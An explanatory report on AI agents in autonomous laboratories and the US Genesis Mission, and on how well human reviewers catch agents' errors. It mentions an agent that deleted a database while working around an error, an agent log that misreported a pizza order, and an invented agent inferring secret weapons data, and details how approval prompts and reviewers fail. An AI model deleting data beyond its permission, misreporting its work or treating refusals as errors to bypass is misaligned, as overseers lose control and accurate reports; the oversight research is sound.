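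In its longest reported run, AutoDNA stored digital data in 78 strands of DNA and read the data back correctly. The Chinese news site Sina (新浪网) reports in *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026) that the run took 203.5 hours and 11,382 hardware steps. People mostly cleared waste and refilled supplies when the system prompted them to.

That is one step every 64 seconds for eight and a half days, and most steps, such as moving a plate, need no scientific judgement. AutoDNA simulates its code before running it, and in one case the simulation caught an attempt to take a reading before the sample was in the instrument. A person approving a step every minute could easily have missed that error.

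Google has also let a model write code for laboratory equipment. *惊！AI开始亲自动手做实验了* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet Synced (机器之心), describes how Gemini 3 Deep Think planned how to grow three thin semiconductor materials in a furnace and wrote the control code within minutes. All three grew at the first attempt, including two that the researchers had never made in that furnace.

Access is also getting cheaper. Ginkgo opened its cloud laboratory to outside researchers in March 2026, with prices starting at $39 a run. The US government is connecting AI agents to its national laboratories through the Genesis Mission.

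### What models know about laboratory hazards

If software checks only whether a robot can carry out a plan, a person or another system has to check whether the plan is dangerous. Researchers have tested whether models can do this.

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. GPT-4o answered 87% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 70% when asked to list the hazards in a scenario. The models were worst at identifying improper operation, where they averaged 53%. They tended to focus on dramatic dangers and miss others. GPT-4o-mini scored highest partly because it wrote longer lists, and GPT-4o beat it when every model had to name a fixed number of hazards. Listing more warnings can therefore raise a model's score while making it harder for a person to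 find the important ones.

The newer test, *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026), is closer to what a robot would face in a laboratory. Across 164 tasks, models get a robot's camera view of a workbench, sink or fume hood and have to identify what is unsafe, explain the risk and plan what to do.

| | Multiple choice | Overall score, open answers | Plans that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 50.0% |
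| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 74.9% | 48.6% | 49.4% |
| People | 92.0% | 87.3% | 85.4% |

The companies have replaced all of these models, and the current ones may do much better. But in both tests, models could often recognise a hazard when it was among the options but missed it when nobody mentioned it. Sun and colleagues found that multiple-choice results were a poor guide to safe behaviour in the laboratory scenes. A laboratory that wants to know whether a new model can review its plans should therefore test it on whole plans containing hidden errors.

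The test also sorts tasks into four levels of risk. The model may carry out harmless tasks alone, must check itself on low-risk ones, must stop and alert a person at moderate risk, and must refuse at high risk. This only works if the model picks the right level. On moderate-risk and high-risk tasks, GPT-5.2 was right 67% of the time and people were right 94.5% of the time.

People may trust the answers anyway. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame in which more than 30% expressed moderate to high trust in suggestions from language models.

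### Accidents, false findings and steps that add up

A collision like the one VERID prevented can break an instrument, but software can predict it from measurements. Dangerous mixtures are harder to predict, because the software needs data on what is in each container and how the contents react. VERID's design includes rules about which chemicals may be mixed, although its published tests used only food colouring and water. Many checks in other systems cover only volumes, positions and stock, so a mixture can pass them all and still give off a harmful gas.

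False results do damage more slowly. In 2023 the A-Lab's team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper was later corrected, as Sisson reports. Approving each experiment beforehand wouldn't have prevented this, because the dispute was about how to interpret the results. Someone also has to approve the conclusions, ideally before a model uses them to plan more experiments.

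A control experiment can catch some of a model's mistakes. In one of Google's protein projects, an agent found what looked like a better molecule, but a control showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. *设计、实验、纠错全部自己来* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the agent then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Researchers there still review the sequences, check the plans and supervise the robots.

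Faulty equipment can also make a good idea look bad. In another Google experiment with a furnace, attempts to repeat a promising result succeeded only 11.5% of the time. Researchers traced most of the problem to leaking seals, and after repairs the rate rose to 68%. A model given only the measurements might have abandoned the recipe. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts this kind of work with mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer at once. A test in biology is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question, so a mistake can go unnoticed for longer.

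Step-by-step approval is worst at catching hazards that build up over many steps. Suppose an agent sends the leftovers of each experiment to the same waste container. Each experiment is harmless, and so is each leftover by itself, but after three weeks the container holds a mixture that nobody planned and that may react. A person who approved the experiments one by one would have made no obvious mistake, because no single request showed what was in the container.

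Keeping running totals would catch hazards that build up over several steps better than requiring another signature. The laboratory could record what has gone into each container, how much of each material an agent has used and what its experiments have produced, then require approval when a total passes a limit. These records would also help against misuse, because somebody could divide a forbidden project into requests that each look ordinary. They would not help much if the requests went to several laboratories that don't share records.

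### Biosafety committees and dual-use review

Laboratories required sign-off for some work long before AI agents existed. In the United States, an institution that receives federal health-research money for work with recombinant DNA generally needs a biosafety committee. A scientist tells the committee which organisms and genes a project involves and how the laboratory will contain them. Once the committee approves the project, the scientist has to return if the plan changes significantly. In a dual-use review, reviewers consider whether well-meant research could also help somebody do harm.

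Both are forms of prior authorisation, so they suit autonomous laboratories better than one might think. A committee doesn't need to know which of 78 mixtures goes into which well. One that met monthly could have kept up with GPT-5's six rounds in six months, but not with an agent that changed direction every hour.

An approval process would have to distinguish the changes that matter. GPT-5's requests for new ingredients, for example, mattered because each purchase widened the range of experiments it could design. Smith and colleagues mention commercial availability as the test for buying them, which was fine for ordinary laboratory supplies. In a laboratory that handles dangerous material, adding an item to the list should need approval from someone who knows the hazards. These requests would be rare enough for that person to think about each one.

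The committee also relies on a scientist who understands the project and can answer questions. If an agent wrote the application, the scientist who signs it may know little more than the committee does. The committee could ask the scientist to explain the riskiest step without the agent's help, and turn down the application if the scientist can't.

*Safe-SDL* (2026) points out that traditional laboratory safety also depends on people being present to judge and intervene. A chemist who smells something odd will stop, even if the approved plan is to continue, but a robot will carry on unless it has a suitable sensor and an instruction to react. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) therefore treats software checks as an addition to institutional approval and on-site training, which remain necessary.

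Cloud laboratories complicate approval further, because the customer's committee may never have seen the robots and the operator may not know the purpose of the work. A private company without the relevant federal funding may not need a committee. A sensible operator would ask for the name of the person responsible and proof of any approval the work requires, and would keep the right to refuse the work.

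### Who is asking when an agent orders DNA

Many biology projects need DNA made to order, and the supplier can refuse an order before making it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule. According to *CRC-Screen* (2026), suppliers compare each order with lists of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, pass suspicious orders to a person, and sometimes ask the customer for further confirmation.

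The comparison with the lists works the same way whether a scientist or an agent placed the order, but the check on the customer does not. If an agent orders through a university's account, the supplier sees a respectable university. In the PocketOS case, Railway similarly accepted a valid key as proof that somebody had approved the deletion. If the supplier emails the university about a suspicious order, the agent might write a convincing reply before anyone there has seen the question.

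An inexpensive fix would be to let agents prepare orders but require a named person to place them. The supplier would phone that person about any order it flags, and most orders would go through as quickly as before.

Suppliers' screening of orders was already imperfect. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2023 test in which nearly all the suppliers filled orders that the testers had disguised. AI tools for designing proteins and DNA make screening harder, since lists of known threats are less useful against new designs. *Building Barricades* (2026) recommends longer lists and also screening for suspicious combinations of purchases, while notifying customers and respecting privacy law. Checking combinations matters more as agents take over planning, because a supplier that looks at one item at a time sees only one step of the plan.

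Some laboratories won't need to order DNA. AutoDNA makes its own, so any screening has to happen inside the laboratory. *Building Barricades* notes that manufacturers of benchtop DNA machines routinely screen sequences for some threats. Delley and colleagues propose going further, with software that detects when an agent's plan involves making DNA or RNA and automatically sends it for screening. VERID doesn't do this yet, which hardly matters in a laboratory that works only with food colouring, but it should have such a check before anyone connects a DNA machine.

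### Safeguards first, or no sign-off for routine work

*Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (2024) argues that developers of scientific agents should put safety ahead of independence. It proposes rules for the people who build and use the agents, training that makes the agents safer, and feedback from the environment so that agents can take the effects of their actions into account. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, connects this with a more cautious proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't act independently.

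The argument for putting safeguards first is that a laboratory can give the model more independence once they work, but can't reverse an injury or the release of a pathogen. This order delays useful research, though, and in a laboratory that mixes sugars and salts, waiting for reliable safety training would prevent hardly any harm.

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto put into practice the opposing view, that routine experiments need no sign-off once a person has set the limits. They had an agent find which of several reactions produced the most of a dye, using an instrument that measures the contents of chemical samples. People had designed and prepared the samples. A researcher approved the goal, method, permitted samples and number of measurements once, then switched the agent on. During the longest stretch without a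 message from the researcher, almost eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

Software refused or postponed 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls during the campaign. In one of these, the agent tried to start measuring before the researcher had switched on the equipment, and it then asked the researcher to do so. Chemists agreed with the agent's reading of the data, and separate software reproduced the ranking.

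The experiment supports letting routine measurements run without human approval, but only for work like this. The agent measured samples and never mixed any. The checks covered permission and equipment, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these checks could not identify hazardous experiments. Nobody tested the emergency stop during the run.

The limits were easy to change. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher wanted every sample measured and raised the maximum from 20 measurements to 30. The approval screen had no way to amend a campaign, so the change was made directly in the underlying record. The campaign used only 20 measurements, and ten more measurements of a dye would have harmed nobody. But a laboratory that no longer requires approval for each experiment relies almost entirely on its limits, so changing a limit should require at least as much approval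 as setting it.

Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* says that machines should free scientists from the bench for, among other things, "consequential judgments about risk, safety, and ethics". To make those judgements, scientists need to hear about an experiment when its risk changes. Good reasons to ask them include a new ingredient, a much larger amount, a new kind of instrument or a surprising result, but not another routine measurement of the same dye.

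## The Genesis Mission: AI agents in the US national laboratories

The Genesis Mission is a US government programme that connects AI agents to the Department of Energy's data, supercomputers and automated laboratories. Some of the department's 17 national laboratories study galaxies and batteries, and three (Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia) also work on nuclear weapons. An agent there could start a dangerous experiment, as in any robotic laboratory, but it could also work out a secret from data it had permission to read.

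### What the order set up

President Trump launched the programme with an executive order on 24 November 2025, which the Federal Register published as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). It tells the department to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that combines supercomputers, government and company datasets, scientific models, AI agents, and tools for experiments and manufacturing directed by AI. The deadlines were short:

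| Due by | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific challenges |
| 22 February | Identify the available computers and networks |
| 24 March | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add other datasets securely |
| 22 July | Review which laboratories and factories could run AI-directed experiments |
| 21 August | Try to demonstrate the platform on one challenge |
| 24 November | Send the president a first annual report |

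By January the Department of Energy had brought two dozen technology companies into the Genesis Mission, according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*. OpenAI has an agreement with the department, and AMD is building two supercomputers with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model*. The programme had 297 projects by October, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

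### What was running by late 2026

*ModCon and AmSC Interconnections* (Corley, 2026) describes what agents did at an April event for the teams building the platform. A researcher typed "run MNIST training on Polaris", and Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the program, logged in to the Polaris supercomputer, moved the files, ran the job and reported the result. This took under two minutes, with "zero manual intervention". MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits for beginners, so a mistake would have wasted a few seconds of computing. Another agent moved a program from one supercomputer to another in 55 minutes and got past six errors by itself.

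Corley lists that self-recovery among the successes, and recovering from a missing software library is one. But the PocketOS agent was also trying to get past an error when it deleted the database. Before an agent on a supercomputer works around an error, it has to tell whether the error is a fault it may fix or a refusal it must respect.

The platform was still limited. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that the department showed it on 22 July in a pre-recorded video, which slightly disappointed some of the audience. The American Science Cloud is the part of the platform that links the laboratories' computers and data. According to its *Model Access Gateway (MAG)*, in late October only approved teams with small first-phase awards could use the platform's gateway to AI models, and agentic workflows were "planned but not yet active". But on 3 December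 the programme's director, Darío Gil, said the department was already deploying agents across its laboratories (Dille, *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*, 2026). Both can be true, because laboratories can run agents without going through the gateway.

*Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026) lists a project in which agents would help control particle accelerators in real time. A bad command could damage equipment before an operator had read it.

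### Open science and weapons work on one platform

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear arsenal, is working with the open-science laboratories to build the platform's core. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) lists help with design and manufacturing for nuclear deterrence among the planned uses of agents. NNSA will handle the security challenges separately, but some tools will serve both security work and open science. Corley describes one that would let users assemble workflows in plain English from about 350 models and agents belonging to the department and NNSA.

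The June 2026 memorandum NSPM-11 pushed the programme further towards security work. In section 4(d), the White House ordered the energy secretary to use Genesis to develop AI for national security missions. Section 4(f) gave energy, defence and intelligence officials until 3 October to start exchanging data and models through systems "accessible across multiple enclaves", which are separately secured parts of a computer system. These exchanges could save agencies from each building the same model, but they also bring together information that used to be kept apart.

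This doesn't mean that an agent working on batteries can open weapons designs. The Idaho laboratory's computing policy, for instance, bans classified information from its shared research machines, according to C3+3. Sensitive but unclassified material, such as company secrets and export-controlled data, is the harder problem, because some projects will have good reasons to use it alongside public data.

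### Who may use it, and what needs approval

The American Science Cloud's *Getting Started* sets out the rules on access. A project needs a Genesis award before it can join, staff review each account, and the lead scientist approves each member. Approving a member doesn't include approving what that member's agent does later.

The executive order requires the "highest standards of vetting" for users and compliance with rules on classification, export control and cybersecurity. It leaves the details to the department, and slides from late March show that an expert group was still working on the cybersecurity and vetting plan. Corley's list of gaps to close by October included the manual approval of login identities, which the team wanted to automate for more than 100 teams. Automation could still check each name against a list of award holders, but it would remove a chance for a person to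 notice something odd.

The order sets no test that a model must pass before it joins the platform. A safety team is building agents that attack a model to find its weaknesses. These agents produce a report with suggested actions, but Corley doesn't describe a power to keep a model out. NSPM-11 separately ordered standard methods for testing national security AI, and officials may keep parts of those methods unpublished.

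The order has no clause on human approval of experiments, simulations or anything else an agent does. The Department of Energy sensibly advises project teams to start with the least autonomy that solves the problem, make an agent's first task read-only, and review its changes before letting it do more. If the agent behaves unexpectedly, teams are advised to stop the run, keep the logs and reduce its permissions before trying again, which is roughly what OpenAI's responders failed to do on 27 June.

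The department also warns that access to a model or agent does not by itself authorise anyone to use data or act with a tool. But the advice leaves each team to choose its own "approval points". It doesn't identify any experiment or simulation that a person must approve, or specify who would approve an experiment that a team in Tennessee runs on a robot in California.

Other rules may fill part of this gap. Laboratories have their own safety procedures, NSPM-11 has a classified annex, and the Department of Energy's *Request Resources* links to a separate register of governance. The July review of robotic laboratories was supposed to cover the operational standards they need, so it could have produced approval rules. The department doesn't appear to have published the results.

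### Three permitted sources and a result nobody cleared

Suppose a project is forecasting shortages of a metal that manufacturers use in batteries and, in small amounts, in weapons parts. (The example is invented, but critical minerals are one of the programme's main subjects.) The team's agent has permission to read three sources:

- public statistics, which show that 100 tonnes of the metal reached the US market last year
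- confidential figures from suppliers, which show that civilian buyers took 92 tonnes
- controlled delivery records from a weapons plant, which give dates but no amounts

The agent subtracts 92 from 100 and assigns the remaining 8 tonnes to the plant. The records show twelve deliveries in the first half of the year and four in the second, so if the loads were equal, each was half a tonne. The agent then writes in its forecast that the plant's demand fell from 6 tonnes to 2. This helps predict shortages, but a foreign intelligence service could read it as a sign that weapons production had slowed sharply. None of the three sources included the fall in demand, and nobody decided that the team could publish it.

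The agent broke no access rule. Data owners normally judge their own data, as the National Laboratory of the Rockies requires in its *Data Security Policy*, and each owner here might have judged correctly. US classification rules allow officials to classify a combination of unclassified facts, but an official has to notice the combination first.

A human analyst could have done the same sum, but an agent can try many more combinations. At the April event, the critical minerals team put 90 data tables into the shared catalogue in under two hours. Ninety tables can form 117,480 groups of three. Someone who spent one minute on each group would need almost 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, to check them all in advance.

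Separate enclaves would reduce the risk. The American Science Cloud's *Webinar Q&A* promises different enclaves for data of different sensitivity, with access that depends on the user's account. If the delivery records were in an enclave that the agent couldn't enter, the agent could establish only that 8 tonnes had gone somewhere. Checking the account alone wouldn't help, because this account was allowed to read all three sources. And a team that can show it needs all three sources will probably get an enclave that contains them.

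A laboratory can instead restrict the agent's tools. Berkeley Lab runs its own gateway to commercial models, and its *Cloud Provider Terms of Service* states that the gateway is not cleared for controlled information or material under confidentiality agreements. An agent using that gateway should therefore see only the public statistics, if users follow the rule or software enforces it. A laboratory could also let the agent read and calculate but not send email, publish or copy files out of the enclave. The agent would still work out the plant's demand, but the figure would stay in the enclave until a person took it out.

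Of these limits, only a review before results leave examines the result itself, so I would rely on it most. The reviewer would need to see the list of sources as well as the forecast, and to know what the plant keeps secret. A battery chemist might approve the sentence about falling demand without realising it was sensitive. Software could help by giving each result the strictest label of any of its sources, so the forecast could not leave until someone qualified lowered the label.

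That rule would hold up many harmless results. The delay would be much smaller if teams ran the agent on public data whenever that was enough and used the mixed enclave only for other questions. The reviewer would then have a few forecasts to read properly each week instead of hundreds.

### The case for speed, and the criticism

Through the Genesis Mission, the department aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2025). Gil has gone further, predicting that research will become a hundred times faster (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery*, 2026). His goals include commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s (Axios, *What's next for the Genesis Mission*, 2026).

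Agents can plausibly help with this. Corley points out that a scientist who can describe a calculation in plain English no longer has to learn each supercomputer's commands. GovCIO Media & Research's *What Battery Recycling Could Tell Us About AI's Role in Experimentation* describes a team of agents at the SLAC laboratory in California that is working on recovering minerals from used batteries, in a project meant to cut the number of physical experiments. For open simulations like these, asking a person to approve each run would waste time and protect almost nobody. The argument for speed is weaker once a result draws on controlled data or an agent operates a large machine. Some laboratory staff seem to agree. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal AI Enters a Storming Phase Under the Genesis Mission*, one says that autonomous capability "has to be assured".

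Published criticism has mostly been about funding. Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat who supports the mission, told a hearing that the administration had proposed a 7% cut to the department's Office of Science and "fired world-class scientists", according to the American Institute of Physics. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that Gil disputes claims that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. The cuts also matter for approval, because reviewing sensitive results requires people who know the subject.

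No government auditor appears to have published a review of the programme's safeguards by early December. The annual report due in November must cover the platform's capabilities, users, discoveries and partnerships. The order doesn't require the report to mention security incidents or agents that exceeded their permissions, or to be published. Gil wants Congress to write the mission into law, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Such a law could require the report to cover both and to go to the committees that fund the programme.

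## How well people catch errors when they must approve an AI's actions

A review of sensitive results, like the one the Genesis Mission's mixed data would need, offers no protection if the reviewer approves everything. By the 1990s, psychologists were testing how well people caught errors made by cockpit computers, and in 2026 several teams ran similar tests with AI agents. In most of these experiments, people missed a large share of the errors. Some changes helped people catch more, but the improvement was usually disappointing.

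### Twelve traps in a flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment, which compared people's errors in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. A hundred times during the session, an event such as a gauge entering its red zone required them to press a button. Half the students had a computer that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told them that the computer could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

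Six of the events came without an announcement. Students who had the computer missed 2.44 of these on average, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. On another six occasions, the computer gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed these instructions an average of 3.92 times out of six, and only one student never did.

On average, the students guessed that the computer announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments tended to make more errors.

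The students with the computer did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for the others. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nonetheless presented the study as a warning about modern cockpits. The computer was worth using if all errors were equally serious, but not if the events it missed included the one that would crash the plane.

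### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answer 23% of the time.

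When the advice came from an AI, people who knew least about the technology switched in about 20% of cases. The rate rose to 25% among people with a little knowledge and experience, and fell to 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people more willing to follow an AI. Switching isn't always a mistake, though, since the advice was sometimes right.

The follow-up study *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. It counted switches to right and wrong AI answers separately. In the easier rounds, where the picture gave enough information to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%, including trials in which the AI was right.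 When the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were about 8% and 18%.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Judging by the number of trials, this figure seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right, so it probably overstates their distrust. Distrust can also be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner after rejecting a correct identification by the ship's own combat system.

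West Point's training may explain why the cadets did better, but the study can't show that it does. The cadets took the survey three years after the public and had already done much better in the practice rounds (77% correct against 52%), although their advantage in the survey remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. The staff who reportedly over-trusted Maven before the Minab strike had a thousand targets to get through, a workload that neither group in the study faced.

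### What people approve when an agent asks

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked most users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This rate alone doesn't show how well users catch errors, because if 99% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users do reject 39% of Claude's plans, but they may do so because they want a different feature, not because they found an error.

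Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. A separate classifier that Anthropic uses to automatically check each action before it happens blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The company had an interest in this result because it was about to make the automatic check the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and people protecting their own database might read more carefully. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

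Many users no longer review an agent's actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that people give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do.

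Programmers do somewhat better when their job is to judge a finished piece of work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants had been told that these tests covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

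Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. More time probably helps, but repairing a defect also takes time, which explains some of the difference. Skill also seems to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants use four strategies to oversee agents operating live websites. The agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people's success at correcting a problematic action once it was visible did not improve as much. Planning with an agent may therefore prevent problematic actions without making people much better at spotting them.

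### Why people approve harmful actions

The number of requests is part of the problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) points out that each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so a filter that sends a person 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends fewer. Even fresh reviewers don't agree on which actions are dangerous. When several people labelled 125 agent actions, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

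An organisation may not notice for a long time that its reviewers have become less careful, because if an agent rarely does harm, careless and careful reviewers produce almost identical records. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this decline can begin well before any failure gets past review.

People who are short of time skip some of the information they are given. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they didn't always read an agent's reasoning closely, because there was too much of it or it took too long. Approval prompts also often contain very little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. The command "python3 setup.py", an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*,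 looks routine, but approving it permits anything the script contains, and studying the line for longer would reveal hardly anything more.

Longer explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues' *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve employees of a large technology company supervised an agent that used a web browser. One asked it to order a pizza, and garlic puffs and fries ended up in the order too. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two of them. On a harder task, calculating what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer.

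Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve people who tested it found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. That is a poor test of whether the answer is right, because an agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a number.

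Over months or years, people may also lose the skill they need to catch errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They also describe a loop in which developers train later models on feedback from people whose judgement has already declined. An agent could then learn from careless approvals that a bad action was acceptable.

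This is plausible, but their position paper relies largely on studies of other kinds of automation and AI use. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers with more experience with AI agents were no better or worse at fixing defects. That is weak evidence against skill loss, because the sample was small and participants reported their own experience.

Concern about blame may also push reviewers towards approval. Delay annoys colleagues, as halting OpenAI's test on 27 June might have done, while a reviewer who approves a harmful action may never hear about it, or can blame the model. There is less direct evidence for this than for fatigue, though practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that time pressure affected how closely they watched. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. If an agent carries on unless someone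 objects, letting it continue will feel like inaction.

Threatening reviewers with blame for bad approvals is a doubtful way to reduce errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make airline pilots feel accountable for how they used cockpit automation, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who felt accountable regardless were more likely to double-check and less likely to make errors, but they may simply have been more conscientious to begin with. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends giving oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to make it meaningful. Authority matters because it lets a reviewer make a colleague wait.

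### An invented day with 10,000 requests

Suppose one person has eight hours to review 10,000 actions proposed by AI agents, and 1% of the actions are harmful. The reviewer can examine all of them, with about 3 seconds for each, or examine only the 200 that nobody could undo, with about 2.4 minutes for each.

| | Review everything | Review only irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions to review | 10,000 | 200 |
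| Time for each | 2.9 seconds | 144 seconds |
| Harmful actions among them | 100 | 2 |
| Share of those caught | 50% | 90% |
| Harmful actions approved | 50 | 0.2 on average |
| Harmful actions that skip review | 0 | 98 |

An average of 0.2 harmful approvals a day is one every five days. The fall from 50 to 0.2 overstates the improvement, because 49 of those 50 were reversible. Irreversible harmful approvals fall from one a day to one every five days. In exchange, 98 reversible harmful actions go ahead, where a reviewer who checked everything would have stopped 49 of them. Monitoring has to catch those 98, and somebody has to undo them.

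The reduction in irreversible harm depends entirely on the assumption that extra time raises the share caught from 50% to 90%, which none of the experiments above shows. If the reviewer did no better than Anthropic's testers, an average of 1.7 of the two harmful irreversible actions would get through each day. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* spent several minutes on each task and still fixed only 39% of the defects. Those defects were designed to be hard to see, so 90% might be realistic for a command that deletes a customer database, as long as the reviewer can tell from the prompt that the command does this.

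The result also depends on someone, or some software, sorting the actions correctly before the reviewer sees them. If a tenth of the irreversible actions were mistaken for reversible ones, 0.2 harmful actions a day would skip review. The reviewer would miss another 0.18, so the total getting through would nearly double. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) makes a similar point using a model of fatigue with assumed settings. Fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter, and an agent's own statement about where a request came from is not a reliable reason to skip approval.

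It also matters that the 98 are actually reversible, as William Baude's lecture notes were thanks to Dropbox. The harm rate may also differ between reversible and irreversible actions. If 5% of the irreversible actions were harmful instead of 1%, there would be ten harmful ones a day, and even a reviewer who caught 90% would approve one of them.

### What makes reviewers better

Training has some of the clearest evidence behind it. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly the simulator alone or in pairs. Students who were told they could check the computer's instructions against the gauges followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions. Those told they must check every instruction followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. A group that also learned about automation bias and the errors it causes followed 2.59. That is about a third fewer than the first group, but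 still 43% of the wrong instructions, and the training did not reduce how often students missed events that the computer failed to announce. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference.

Adding a second person didn't help either. Pairs made as many errors as students working alone, even though both members were told to watch the instruments. The second student also had to work through a sheet of multiplication problems, so this was perhaps not a fair test of a dedicated reviewer, though it does resemble review by a busy colleague.

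Software is a much more effective second reviewer than a person, at least for dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, people alone would have stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, while people and the automatic check together would have stopped 943. Adding people to the software helped far less, as they caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, or 5%. If their errors had been unrelated, people would have been expected to catch about 16. The commands the software missed seem to have been hard for people as well, so it would be wrong to count a tired human as a full extra layer of protection. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is reasonable if such requests are rare and easy to recognise, but the experiment did not test either condition.

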